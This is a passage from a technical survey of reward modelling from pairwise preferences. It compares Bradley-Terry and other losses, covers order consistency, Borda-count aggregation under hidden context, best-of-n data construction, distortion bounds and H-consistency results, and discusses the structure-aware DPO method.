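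The three answers that caused problems with the hinge loss earlier, with Bradley-Terry strengths of 2, 3 and 7, show how the losses differ on the same preferences. Each answer is equally likely to appear on either side of a comparison.

| Loss | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Gap from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (true gaps) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
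| Squared | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A developer can recover the true gaps from the exponential loss by doubling the scores. No single factor corrects the squared loss, which shrinks the gaps by slightly different proportions. Tang and colleagues show that their losses all get the sign right for a model that reads both answers together, and conjecture that some of this carries over to separate scores when Bradley-Terry roughly holds. It doesn't carry over for every loss, since the hinge loss ties A and B even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly.

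The ranking of the losses reverses when judges are unanimous. In a small example that Tang and colleagues take from earlier work, the first of three answers always beats the other two, and the second always beats the third. No finite scores minimize the logistic loss here, because widening the gaps between them always lowers it. A policy trained directly on these pairs, as in DPO, drifts towards always giving the first answer, even with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives all three equally often. The squared loss is minimized at scores of ⅔, 0 and −⅔, which at $\beta = 1$ correspond to a policy that gives the answers 56%, 29% and 15% of the time. These finite gaps come from the shape of the loss, since the data contain no information about how much better the first answer is.

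### Order consistency

If the right order is enough, these distortions of scale don't matter. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the full version of their conference paper, build on this idea. They require that for any two prompt-answer pairs with different true rewards,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

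Order consistency means that $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. It is a property of a single reward model, unlike statistical consistency, which is a property of a loss.

The definition allows the two prompts to differ, so training on same-prompt comparisons cannot guarantee that a model satisfies it. A perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model satisfies the definition within a single prompt, but its offsets between prompts can still be wrong.

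Nobody observes the true reward, so order consistency is measured by how often the reward model's order agrees with the labels. Sun and colleagues prove that high agreement with the labels implies agreement with the true order, but the bound is weak. With both of their main error parameters set to 0.05, the reward model must match 99.75% of the labels, and the labels themselves must be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly all pairs. The bound then guarantees only that the model orders about 75% of pairs correctly, whereas adding the two error rates, 0.25% and 2.7%, gives about 97%. Human preference data as noisy as InstructGPT's cannot meet the conditions for either guarantee.

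### Training a classifier on single answers

Order consistency allows methods that never compute a score gap. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, with the chosen answer labelled as a win and the rejected one as a loss. An ordinary classifier then predicts whether an answer won, and its log odds serve as the reward. Because the classifier takes one answer at a time, a developer can use off-the-shelf methods such as boosted decision trees.

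Under Bradley-Terry, this ranks the answers to a prompt correctly if they all face the same mix of rivals. An answer's chance of winning is the average of $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ over rivals $y'$, and every term in that average rises with $r(x,y)$. But it distorts the gaps between rewards, as the squared loss does.

The classifier also fixes the prompt offset, but this offset doesn't help compare prompts. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win probability is one half for every prompt. An average answer to a prompt whose answers are all excellent therefore gets about the same score as an average answer to a prompt whose answers are all terrible.

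Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 experiments. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) to generate answers to prompts from two Anthropic data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An open-source reward model stood in for the true reward and produced the preference labels, with noise that made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. The reward models being compared were small networks or boosted trees that took as input a numerical summary of each answer, computed by Gemma 2B. Each was trained on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons and evaluated by the open-source model's reward for the answer it picked from 500 samples.

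The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry training, and their performance fell less as label noise increased. At the default noise level, where 28% to 30% of labels were wrong, they did better at every amount of data. Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

The classifiers' lead is surprising because the simulated judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They pick the better answer with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the scaled reward gap. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, Bradley-Terry training would have done at least as well as the classifiers, so their advantage must come from limited data, limited networks or the details of training. The experiments also don't establish that the classifier would be as good a target for reinforcement learning, because a distorted reward scale does no harm in best-of-500.

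### Which uses survive which changes

Perfect Bradley-Terry training determines the score only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. If the judges' consistency is unknown, a scale factor shared by all prompts is also undetermined. Methods that recover only the order within each prompt determine the score only up to a strictly increasing function, which can also differ between prompts.

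| Use | Add an offset to each prompt | Multiply all scores by $a>0$ | Apply an increasing function within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Fixed threshold across prompts | Decisions can change | Same decisions if the threshold is also multiplied by $a$ | Decisions can change |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same optimal policy | Same optimal policy if $\beta$ is also multiplied by $a$ | Optimal policy can change, and no $\beta$ need restore it |

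**Best-of-n.** Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which response scores highest. Adding an offset and multiplying by a positive number are both strictly increasing functions, so this proves every entry in the row.

**Threshold.** An answer with a score of 0.6 passes a threshold of 0.5, but fails once an offset of −0.2 lowers its score to 0.4. The same example covers the last entry, because adding an offset is an increasing function. For the middle entry, $a\hat r \ge at$ exactly when $\hat r \ge t$, so a developer who knows $a$ can change the threshold from $t$ to $at$. Otherwise, the developer has to choose a new threshold from labelled answers.

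**Reinforcement learning.** The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. An offset $c(x)$ multiplies every answer's weight by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying $\hat r$ and $\beta$ by the same number leaves $\hat r/\beta$, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

For the last entry, take three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Squaring the scores gives 4, 1 and 0, which preserves the order. The optimal policy's log ratios to the reference policy, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, differ between answers in proportion to their scores' differences. The two gaps between adjacent answers were therefore equal before squaring, but afterwards one is three times the other. Changing $\beta$ scales both gaps by the same factor, so it cannot make them equal again.

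Skalse and colleagues prove a many-step counterpart of the offset result for policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference policy. They also find that error-free comparisons are not enough to identify an optimal policy when actions have random outcomes, because the agent must weigh a small sure gain against a chance of a large one, and comparisons reveal only order.

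According to this table, a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model is good enough for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but not for thresholds. Reinforcement learning, however, needs the gaps between rewards to be right. If training recovers only the order, reinforcement learning achieves less true reward, by an amount that depends on the distortion and on $\beta$.

Some differences between losses behave like a change of scale. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies directly on preference pairs with several losses and many values of $\beta$, using a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the judge. The losses reached similar best win rates at similar KL divergences from the starting policy, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and squared hinge losses and about 10 for most of the others. A developer who switched losses without retuning $\beta$ could easily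 mistake the effect of a poorly tuned $\beta$ for a difference in quality between the losses.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The direct way to fix the offsets is to ask judges to compare answers to different prompts. If those choices also follow Bradley-Terry, matching the score gaps forces $c(x)=c(x')$. A chain of such comparisons across the prompts leaves one constant for the whole data set, which a single well-chosen threshold can absorb. Gao and Zhou prove a similar result for items that are either good or bad. They show that a score trained with the exponential loss on pairs from the whole population also classifies single items well with the right threshold.

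Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than answers to the same prompt, so judges should mislabel fewer pairs. In the paper's example with normally distributed rewards, judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and increasing the variance of the rewards tenfold raises this to 84.3%.

In one set of experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs performed better than those trained on the same number of same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, from which the reward model often learned nothing useful. It was smaller when they consisted of the best and worst answers.

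The judge in these experiments was a reward model, which can put any two texts on one scale. A person may have no stable opinion about whether a good limerick is better than an adequate explanation of tax law. The gains are evidence of cleaner labels, but they do not show that the offsets are right, since best-of-n ignores offsets. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the resulting scores support a common threshold.

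## When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The guarantees so far assume that all judges share one true reward and differ only by noise. Suppose instead that the judges are a chatbot's users, who want different things. For 51% of them, answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of benefit, and for the other 49%, B is better by 10 units. Each user picks the answer that is better for them, so A wins 51% of comparisons, and the logistic loss is lowest when A scores higher than B by $\log(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$. Yet giving everyone B instead of A would raise the average benefit by $0.49 \times 10 - 0.51 \times 1 = 4.39$ units.

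More data would only make the estimate of the 0.04 gap more precise. Training has not failed either, because the Bradley-Terry model can fit the preference rate on a single pair. The surrogate regret is zero, and so is the misranking regret, because a majority does choose A. The comparisons would be the same if the 49% gained only 0.1 units from B, but A would then be the better answer on average.

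*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts a minority badly.

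### What the fitted score ranks by

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals an answer's average probability of beating the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and scores that can take any value.

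The proof takes one line of calculus. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of judges who pick $a$ over $b$. Setting the derivative of the logistic loss for each answer's score to zero gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b),$$

where both sums count $a$ against itself as one half. The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. The squared loss also ranks answers by average win rate, so the two losses can disagree about the gaps but not the order.

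When people always pick the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile across people's rankings of all the answers. This average doesn't reflect how much an answer matters to someone. An answer that gets one person into college contributes the same amount as another person's favourite poem if each is at the top of that person's ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit if the differences between people act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because people differ far more about the grant than about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no deterministic method can recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone.

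Their experiment used an Anthropic data set in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. They attribute the combined result to Borda-style aggregation, but almost any way of averaging the two objectives would produce a rate between those of the two separate models.

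They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the best case, ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the combined model's.

### The order depends on which pairs judges compare

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red beats green by five votes to none, so red has the highest Borda count, with seven votes across all the pairwise comparisons against six for blue and two for green.

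If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the logistic loss puts red 0.31 above blue and predicts that red would win 58% of their contests, although it wins only 40%. Comparing red with blue more often changes the order:

| Share of comparisons between red and blue | Fitted order of red and blue |
|---|---|
| One third | Red ahead by 0.31 |
| One half | Tie |
| 80% | Blue ahead by 0.29 |
| All | Blue ahead by 0.41 |

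The remaining comparisons are split equally between the other two pairs. The people and their preferences are the same in every row, and all the figures are for unlimited data.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training minimises the average surrogate regret, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no score fits every pair, these weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

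Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect, which voting theorists call a clone effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses that reward models inherit from the Borda count. In the colour example, adding three near-identical shades of red puts blue ahead, because each red is now compared with three others that it beats only half the time, while blue is compared with three more that it beats 60% of the time. A language model that keeps producing close variants of one answer could shift the order in the same way.

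A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. Pukdee and colleagues show that preferences follow the model exactly whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The fitted score is $\log(p_+/p_-)$ plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. If a developer always labels a strong model's answer as chosen and a weak model's as rejected, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is to give an answer than the weak one. Whether that matches what people want depends on the two models.

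### Preference data built by best-of-n

Developers often build pairs by sampling $N$ answers to a prompt, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with either the worst answer or a random one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs when the judge always identifies the best answer.

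They start with a simpler design, in which the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample. The fitted score then ranks answers in the order of their true reward. Let $F(y)$ be the share of sampled answers that are no better than $y$. If each individual answer is rare, their formula reduces to approximately

$$\hat r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The score depends on an answer's rank among the samples rather than the size of its true reward. The gap in score between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 1.8 for $N=4$ and 8.8 for $N=16$, however much their true rewards differ. Best-of-n selection is unaffected, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, changing how the developer collected the data would act like changing the penalty.

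In the two designs that developers use, the chosen answer always has the higher true reward, so no finite scores minimize the logistic loss, as with unanimous judges. The result then depends on how the model class limits the scores. For a convex, bounded class, the paper proves that the fitted gaps approach those of the corresponding independent designs as $N$ grows. The error is of order $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected answer is random and shrinks exponentially when it is the worst one.

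A larger $N$ widens the gaps, which makes the order of each pair easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the very best answers and leaves few between middling ones. In simulations, a large $N$ gave the highest accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

On real prompts, with another reward model used in place of the true reward, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The 8,192 pairs need four times as many labels but half as many generated answers. In this experiment a small $N$ never became more accurate than a large one, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the range of answers evenly.

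The mix of sampled answers also affected accuracy. On a safety data set, adding more low-scoring answers to the pool improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it considerably. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the fitted gap between two answers grows with the share of samples that fall between them, so mediocre answers help separate harmful ones from acceptable ones.

### Cycles and broken axioms

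Sometimes no order agrees with the judges on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability ⅔. The score gap that best fits each pair is $\log 2$, so the gaps around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle of any three scores must add up to zero. The logistic loss is lowest when all three answers tie, which leaves a surrogate regret of 0.057 nats per comparison that more data cannot remove.

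The colour example, however, contains no cycle. Majorities put blue above red and red above green, and a reward model could easily represent that order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines a test for such cases, called pairwise majority consistency. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can represent it, training should produce that ranking. The paper's other test, Pareto optimality, is even more basic. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher.

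With unrestricted scores and equally frequent pairs, Bradley-Terry training passes the Pareto test, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count. It fails the majority test in the colours example. Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail both tests if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that each person's reward also has this form and that everyone ranks all the answers. The result covers essentially every convex loss in common use, including the exponential and hinge losses.

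In the proof, two answers, $c$ and $c'$, have almost identical features, and everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$. The other answers' features differ much more, so comparisons among those answers largely determine the feature weights. These weights give $c$ a slightly higher score than $c'$. Changing them to correct this pair would increase the loss on the other comparisons by more than it would reduce the loss on this one.

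Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others each beats by majority vote, as closely as a weighted sum of features allows, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority's choice on each pair, but most preference data has only one label per pair. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a less drastic remedy, a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that also satisfies both axioms.

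### How much benefit can be lost

Failing an axiom might do very little harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any permitted policy could achieve to the average benefit of the policy that the method produces. The paper considers a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. Each person has a benefit between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same consistency $b$ for everyone.

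The noise in people's choices again gives some information about strength of preference, because people who are nearly indifferent choose almost at random and their choices largely cancel out in the pooled data. The information is incomplete because the sigmoid flattens out, so when a preference is already strong, making it stronger barely changes the choice probabilities.

Take $b = 4.6$, which means that people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. Suppose that 1% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer $a$ and nothing from any other, while the remaining 99% get nothing from $a$ and 0.0043 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50:50. The average benefit of $a$ is 2.3 times that of any other answer, but if each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is $a$. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that,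 with enough answers to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is about 2.3 at $b=4.6$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, without using a score. For a Bradley-Terry reward model followed by unrestricted optimisation, the paper proves an upper bound equal to the square of the expression above, or about 5.5, and shows that the true figure is worse than Nash learning's.

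With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the reward model's distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. The following numbers follow the construction in the proof, again with $b=4.6$.

| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b'$ | Answer $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 95% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit to 5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of beating $c$ | 5.0% | 5.9% | – |

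In direct comparisons, $a$ beats $b'$ about 70% of the time. But if $c$ appears in the data 100 times as often as either of them, nearly all their comparisons are against $c$, and $b'$ does slightly better than $a$ in those. The reward model therefore scores $b'$ above $a$. This does no harm if the policy can give answer $c$. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$, however, the KL limit leaves a choice between $a$ and $b'$, and training favors $b'$, which has a quarter of the benefit of $a$.

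The example depends on comparison data that is very different from the reference policy's own answers. When developers draw both answers in each pair from the reference policy, the exponential result does not apply, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is. If the two answers in a pair are not independent draws, they prove that the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $b$.

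These are worst cases, and Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to overlapping groups by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring benefit with the ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when choosing a coffee at random. Nash learning therefore did worse for some groups than random choice, even though it has the best possible guarantee for the whole population. These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases, but the experiment did not include a Bradley-Terry reward model.

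### Win rate as the target

All these complaints depend on average benefit or majority rule being the right standard. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue for judging policies by their win rate, the probability that a policy's answer beats an opponent's. They set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data alone. The evaluation must rise with the probability of winning when two fixed answers are compared, and it must weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, where win rates include versions that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

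On this view, the Borda count is a reasonable target because it is the win rate against a randomly chosen rival. Training on the 51:49 example also gives the right result, because A wins more often. Regret in best-of-n could count lost wins instead of lost reward.

Under this argument, the developer still has to choose the opponent and the increasing function, and outside the Bradley-Terry model these choices can change which policy is best. Among the five people ranking colours, blue does best against an opponent that always answers red, winning 60% of the time. Against one that always answers green, red does best and wins every time. The best policy therefore still depends on which pairs are compared, though the developer now chooses the opponent explicitly instead of inheriting it from the data. Zhang and Ranganath also found that optimising win rate directly did worse in practice than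 expected from its theoretical advantages, because the optimisation is difficult.

Average benefit fails their theorem's conditions because it depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which the comparisons don't record. A developer who thinks B is the better answer in the 51:49 example has to find out how much people care in some other way, such as by asking them to rate the answers.

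## Limited models and finite data

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the reward model can be any function and that comparisons are unlimited. In practice, the network has a fixed size, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the data set may hold only tens of thousands of pairs. These limits weaken the link between a small pairwise loss and a correct order.

### Comparing a model with the best in its class

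Let $H$ be the class of score functions that training can reach, such as all settings of one network's weights. An H-consistency bound compares a reward model with the best one in $H$ instead of the best conceivable function. Write $R(h)$ for the misranking error of model $h$, $R^*(H)$ for the lowest error in the class, and add a subscript $\varphi$ for the surrogate loss. Mohri and Zhong use the form

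$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h) - R_\varphi^*(H) + M_\varphi(H)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The new terms are the minimizability gaps:

$$M(H) = R^*(H) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\inf_{h\in H} C(h;\text{pair})\Big],$$

and likewise for the surrogate. Here $C$ is the expected loss on one pair. The first term is the error of the best single model, while the second lets the developer choose a different model from $H$ for every pair. That freedom can only lower the error, which is why the gap is never negative, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) notes.

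Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by one learned weight. In half the comparisons, 80% of judges prefer the longer answer, and in the other half, 80% prefer the shorter one, with the same difference in length. The best separate weights for the two kinds of pair would give an error of 20%, but the best single weight gives 50%, so the misranking gap is 0.3. The logistic loss for a single weight is lowest at zero, where it is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.500 nats for separate weights, so the surrogate gap is 0.193 nats. Even after perfect training, the right-hand side of the square-root bound is $\sqrt{2\times 0.193} = 0.62$. After subtracting the misranking gap of 0.3, the bound still allows a misranking regret of up to 0.32.

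*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the minimizability gap is zero when $H$ contains every function and the loss depends on one item at a time. Pairwise losses can have a nonzero gap even when $H$ contains every function, because each score is used in several pairs. The 0.057 nats that no scores could remove in the earlier cycle of three answers are such a gap. Mohri and Zhong show that the gap for the logistic loss is zero if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and $H$ contains the true reward.

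### A pair that no model can separate

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, showed that no useful H-consistency bound for ranking exists for linear models or small neural networks with bounded weights. Mohri and Zhong extend the result to a broader class of models, with language models in mind. Their theorem has three conditions:

- For any pair and either order, some model in $H$ produces that order.
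- For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are two different answers to some prompt whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in $H$. (They call this equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the usual definition.)
- $H$ contains the model that scores everything zero.

Under these conditions, if $\Gamma$ is continuous at zero and the bound holds for every model and every data distribution, then $\Gamma$ must be at least 1 everywhere. Such a bound is useless because misranking regret never exceeds 1.

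The proof needs only one pair of answers, A and B, whose scores differ by at most 0.01 under every model in the class. All judges prefer B. The best possible loss in the class is at least $\log(1+e^{-0.01}) = 0.688$. The zero model has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, so its surrogate regret within the class is at most 0.005 nats. But the proof counts a tie as ranking A first, which gives the zero model an error of 1, while some model in the class has an error of 0. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero, so $\Gamma(0.005)\ge 1$. Repeating the argument with ever closer pairs replaces 0.005 with values arbitrarily close to zero.

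The result does not depend on the tie rule. By the first condition, some model scores A strictly above B. Its gap is also below 0.01, so its logistic regret is at most 0.01 nats, and its misranking regret is 1 under any tie rule.

### The scope of the theorem

The theorem shows that no single function $\Gamma$ works for all distributions. The distribution in the proof changes with $\varepsilon$ and always puts all its weight on a pair chosen to be hard for the class. The theorem doesn't establish whether training on a fixed data set finds the right order. In the example above, the model with the lowest loss in the class ranks B first, and only models with slightly higher loss get the pair wrong.

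A low logistic loss limits the ranking error, because the loss is at least 0.693 on any comparison where the model contradicts the judge's choice. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means that the model contradicts at most about 10% of the choices. Mohri and Zhong write that driving the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is stronger than their result supports. The zero model in their proof has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. Only its excess loss over the best model in its class comes close to zero, and every model in that class does badly.

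The classical bound from earlier still holds for neural networks, because it holds for every score function. The zero model's surrogate regret relative to the best of all functions is 0.693 nats, so the bound limits its ranking regret to 1.18, which is uninformative because ranking regret can't exceed 1.

It is also doubtful that real networks meet the second condition. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do because they are continuous, but the condition limits the whole class, not each model in it. If a model scores one answer above another, multiplying its scores by a large enough number makes the gap as wide as one likes. A class that can order every pair and allows unlimited rescaling therefore violates the condition. The last layer of a reward model permits such rescaling in principle, although weight penalties and short training runs restrict it. For a class that can order all the pairs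 and rescale its scores, Mohri and Zhong prove that ranking error on a finite set of pairs with unanimous judges is zero once the loss is close enough to zero.

### Whether similar answers differ in reward

Suppose the two inseparable answers are paraphrases whose true rewards differ by 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, so ranking them wrongly adds 0.005 to the misranking regret. Best-of-n would lose 0.01 units of reward by picking the worse one. The theorem assumes unanimous judges, which under Bradley-Terry requires a very large difference in reward. The theorem is therefore a serious concern only where the true rewards of two answers differ much more than the reward model's scores can.

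Nearly identical texts can deserve very different rewards. Two proofs may differ by one sign, or two sets of medical instructions by the word "not". Pukdee and colleagues point out that in reasoning tasks the crucial comparisons are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses. A reward model that treats similar texts alike could therefore be adequate for rewriting emails but not for checking proofs.

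### A margin scaled to semantic distance

To remedy this, Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a margin between scores. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, misranking regret would be at most the logistic regret divided by $\gamma$, apart from the minimizability gaps. No continuous network can meet this requirement if its preference between two answers reverses as the prompt varies smoothly, because the score gap must pass through zero. They therefore build the margin into the loss, replacing $\varphi(u)$ with $\varphi(u-\gamma)$, where $u$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

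A fixed margin asks for the same separation between paraphrases as between a good answer and nonsense. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), scales it instead:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(u - \tau\,\Delta(y_c,y_r)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the gap in DPO's scaled log ratios, and the distance $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. The experiments use a $\tau$ of about 3.4, which gives a margin of 0.07 at a distance of 0.02 and 1.36 at a distance of 0.4.

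The accompanying bound has an extra term for margins that the class cannot reach. If no model separates the pair that motivated the theory by more than 0.01, this term is $\varphi(0.01-\gamma)/\varphi(-\gamma)$, which is about 0.99 for a margin of either 0.7 or 0.07. The bound therefore allows a model with no surrogate regret to have a misranking regret of 0.99. The margin also changes the score gap learned from noisy judges. When they split 75:25, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, but a margin of 0.7 moves the minimum to 1.54. The order is unaffected, but the gaps no longer estimate log odds.

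The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-judged answers. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller mixed set. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table gives average pairwise accuracy over five runs, with test pairs split at the median semantic distance.

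| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct answers | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar answers | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct answers | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar answers | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

Most gains over DPO are about two percentage points, but on the most similar pairs the gain is 11 points. On those pairs, DPO, which has no margin, did worst, and SA-DPO, whose margin is smallest there, did best. The size of a pair's margin evidently doesn't explain the accuracy on that pair.

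In a test of the generated text, PairRM, a model that compares two answers, ranked SA-DPO's answer above DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%. SA-DPO is probably better than DPO by PairRM's rankings, but this evidence comes from a single automated judge.

Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 nearly identical pairs, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong present as evidence that their method keeps the model from learning differences that aren't there. But the final gap between these near-synonyms was about 6.3 with SA-DPO and 1.7 with DPO, so SA-DPO separated them more. The other experiment compared losses on Anthropic's human preference data with a margin of 1. Accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss,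 which penalises large errors most. Human labels are rarely consistent enough for anyone to predict 99.7% of new ones, so that figure probably reflects how well the model fitted its training pairs.

### Clear preferences and faster rates

The square root in the classical bound comes from pairs on which judges are almost evenly divided. A margin condition, also called a low-noise condition, limits how common these pairs are. It is an assumption about the judges, unlike the margin in SA-DPO, which is part of the loss. *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024) works with the standard version, due to Mammen and Tsybakov. Call $|2p-1|$ the lead of the preferred answer. The condition requires that

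$$P\big(\text{lead} \le t\big) \le B\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} \quad\text{for all } t>0,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ this says nothing, at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the share of pairs with a lead below $t$ shrinks in proportion to $t$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 close contests disappear.

To see how this helps, divide the misranked pairs at a lead of $t$. Those with a smaller lead add at most $t \times B\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ to the misranking regret. Each of the others has a logistic regret of at least half its squared lead, so its lead is at most $2/t$ times its logistic regret. Together,

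$$\text{misranking regret} \le B\,t^{1/(1-\alpha)} + \frac{2}{t}\times\text{surrogate regret}.$$

The value of $t$ that balances the two terms gives a bound proportional to the surrogate regret raised to the power $1/(2-\alpha)$. This power is ½ when $\alpha=0$ and ⅔ when $\alpha=\tfrac12$, so tightening the bound tenfold requires 100 times less surrogate regret in the first case and about 32 times less in the second. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) obtains the same powers from a weaker assumption, which depends on how the given model differs from the best possible rule.

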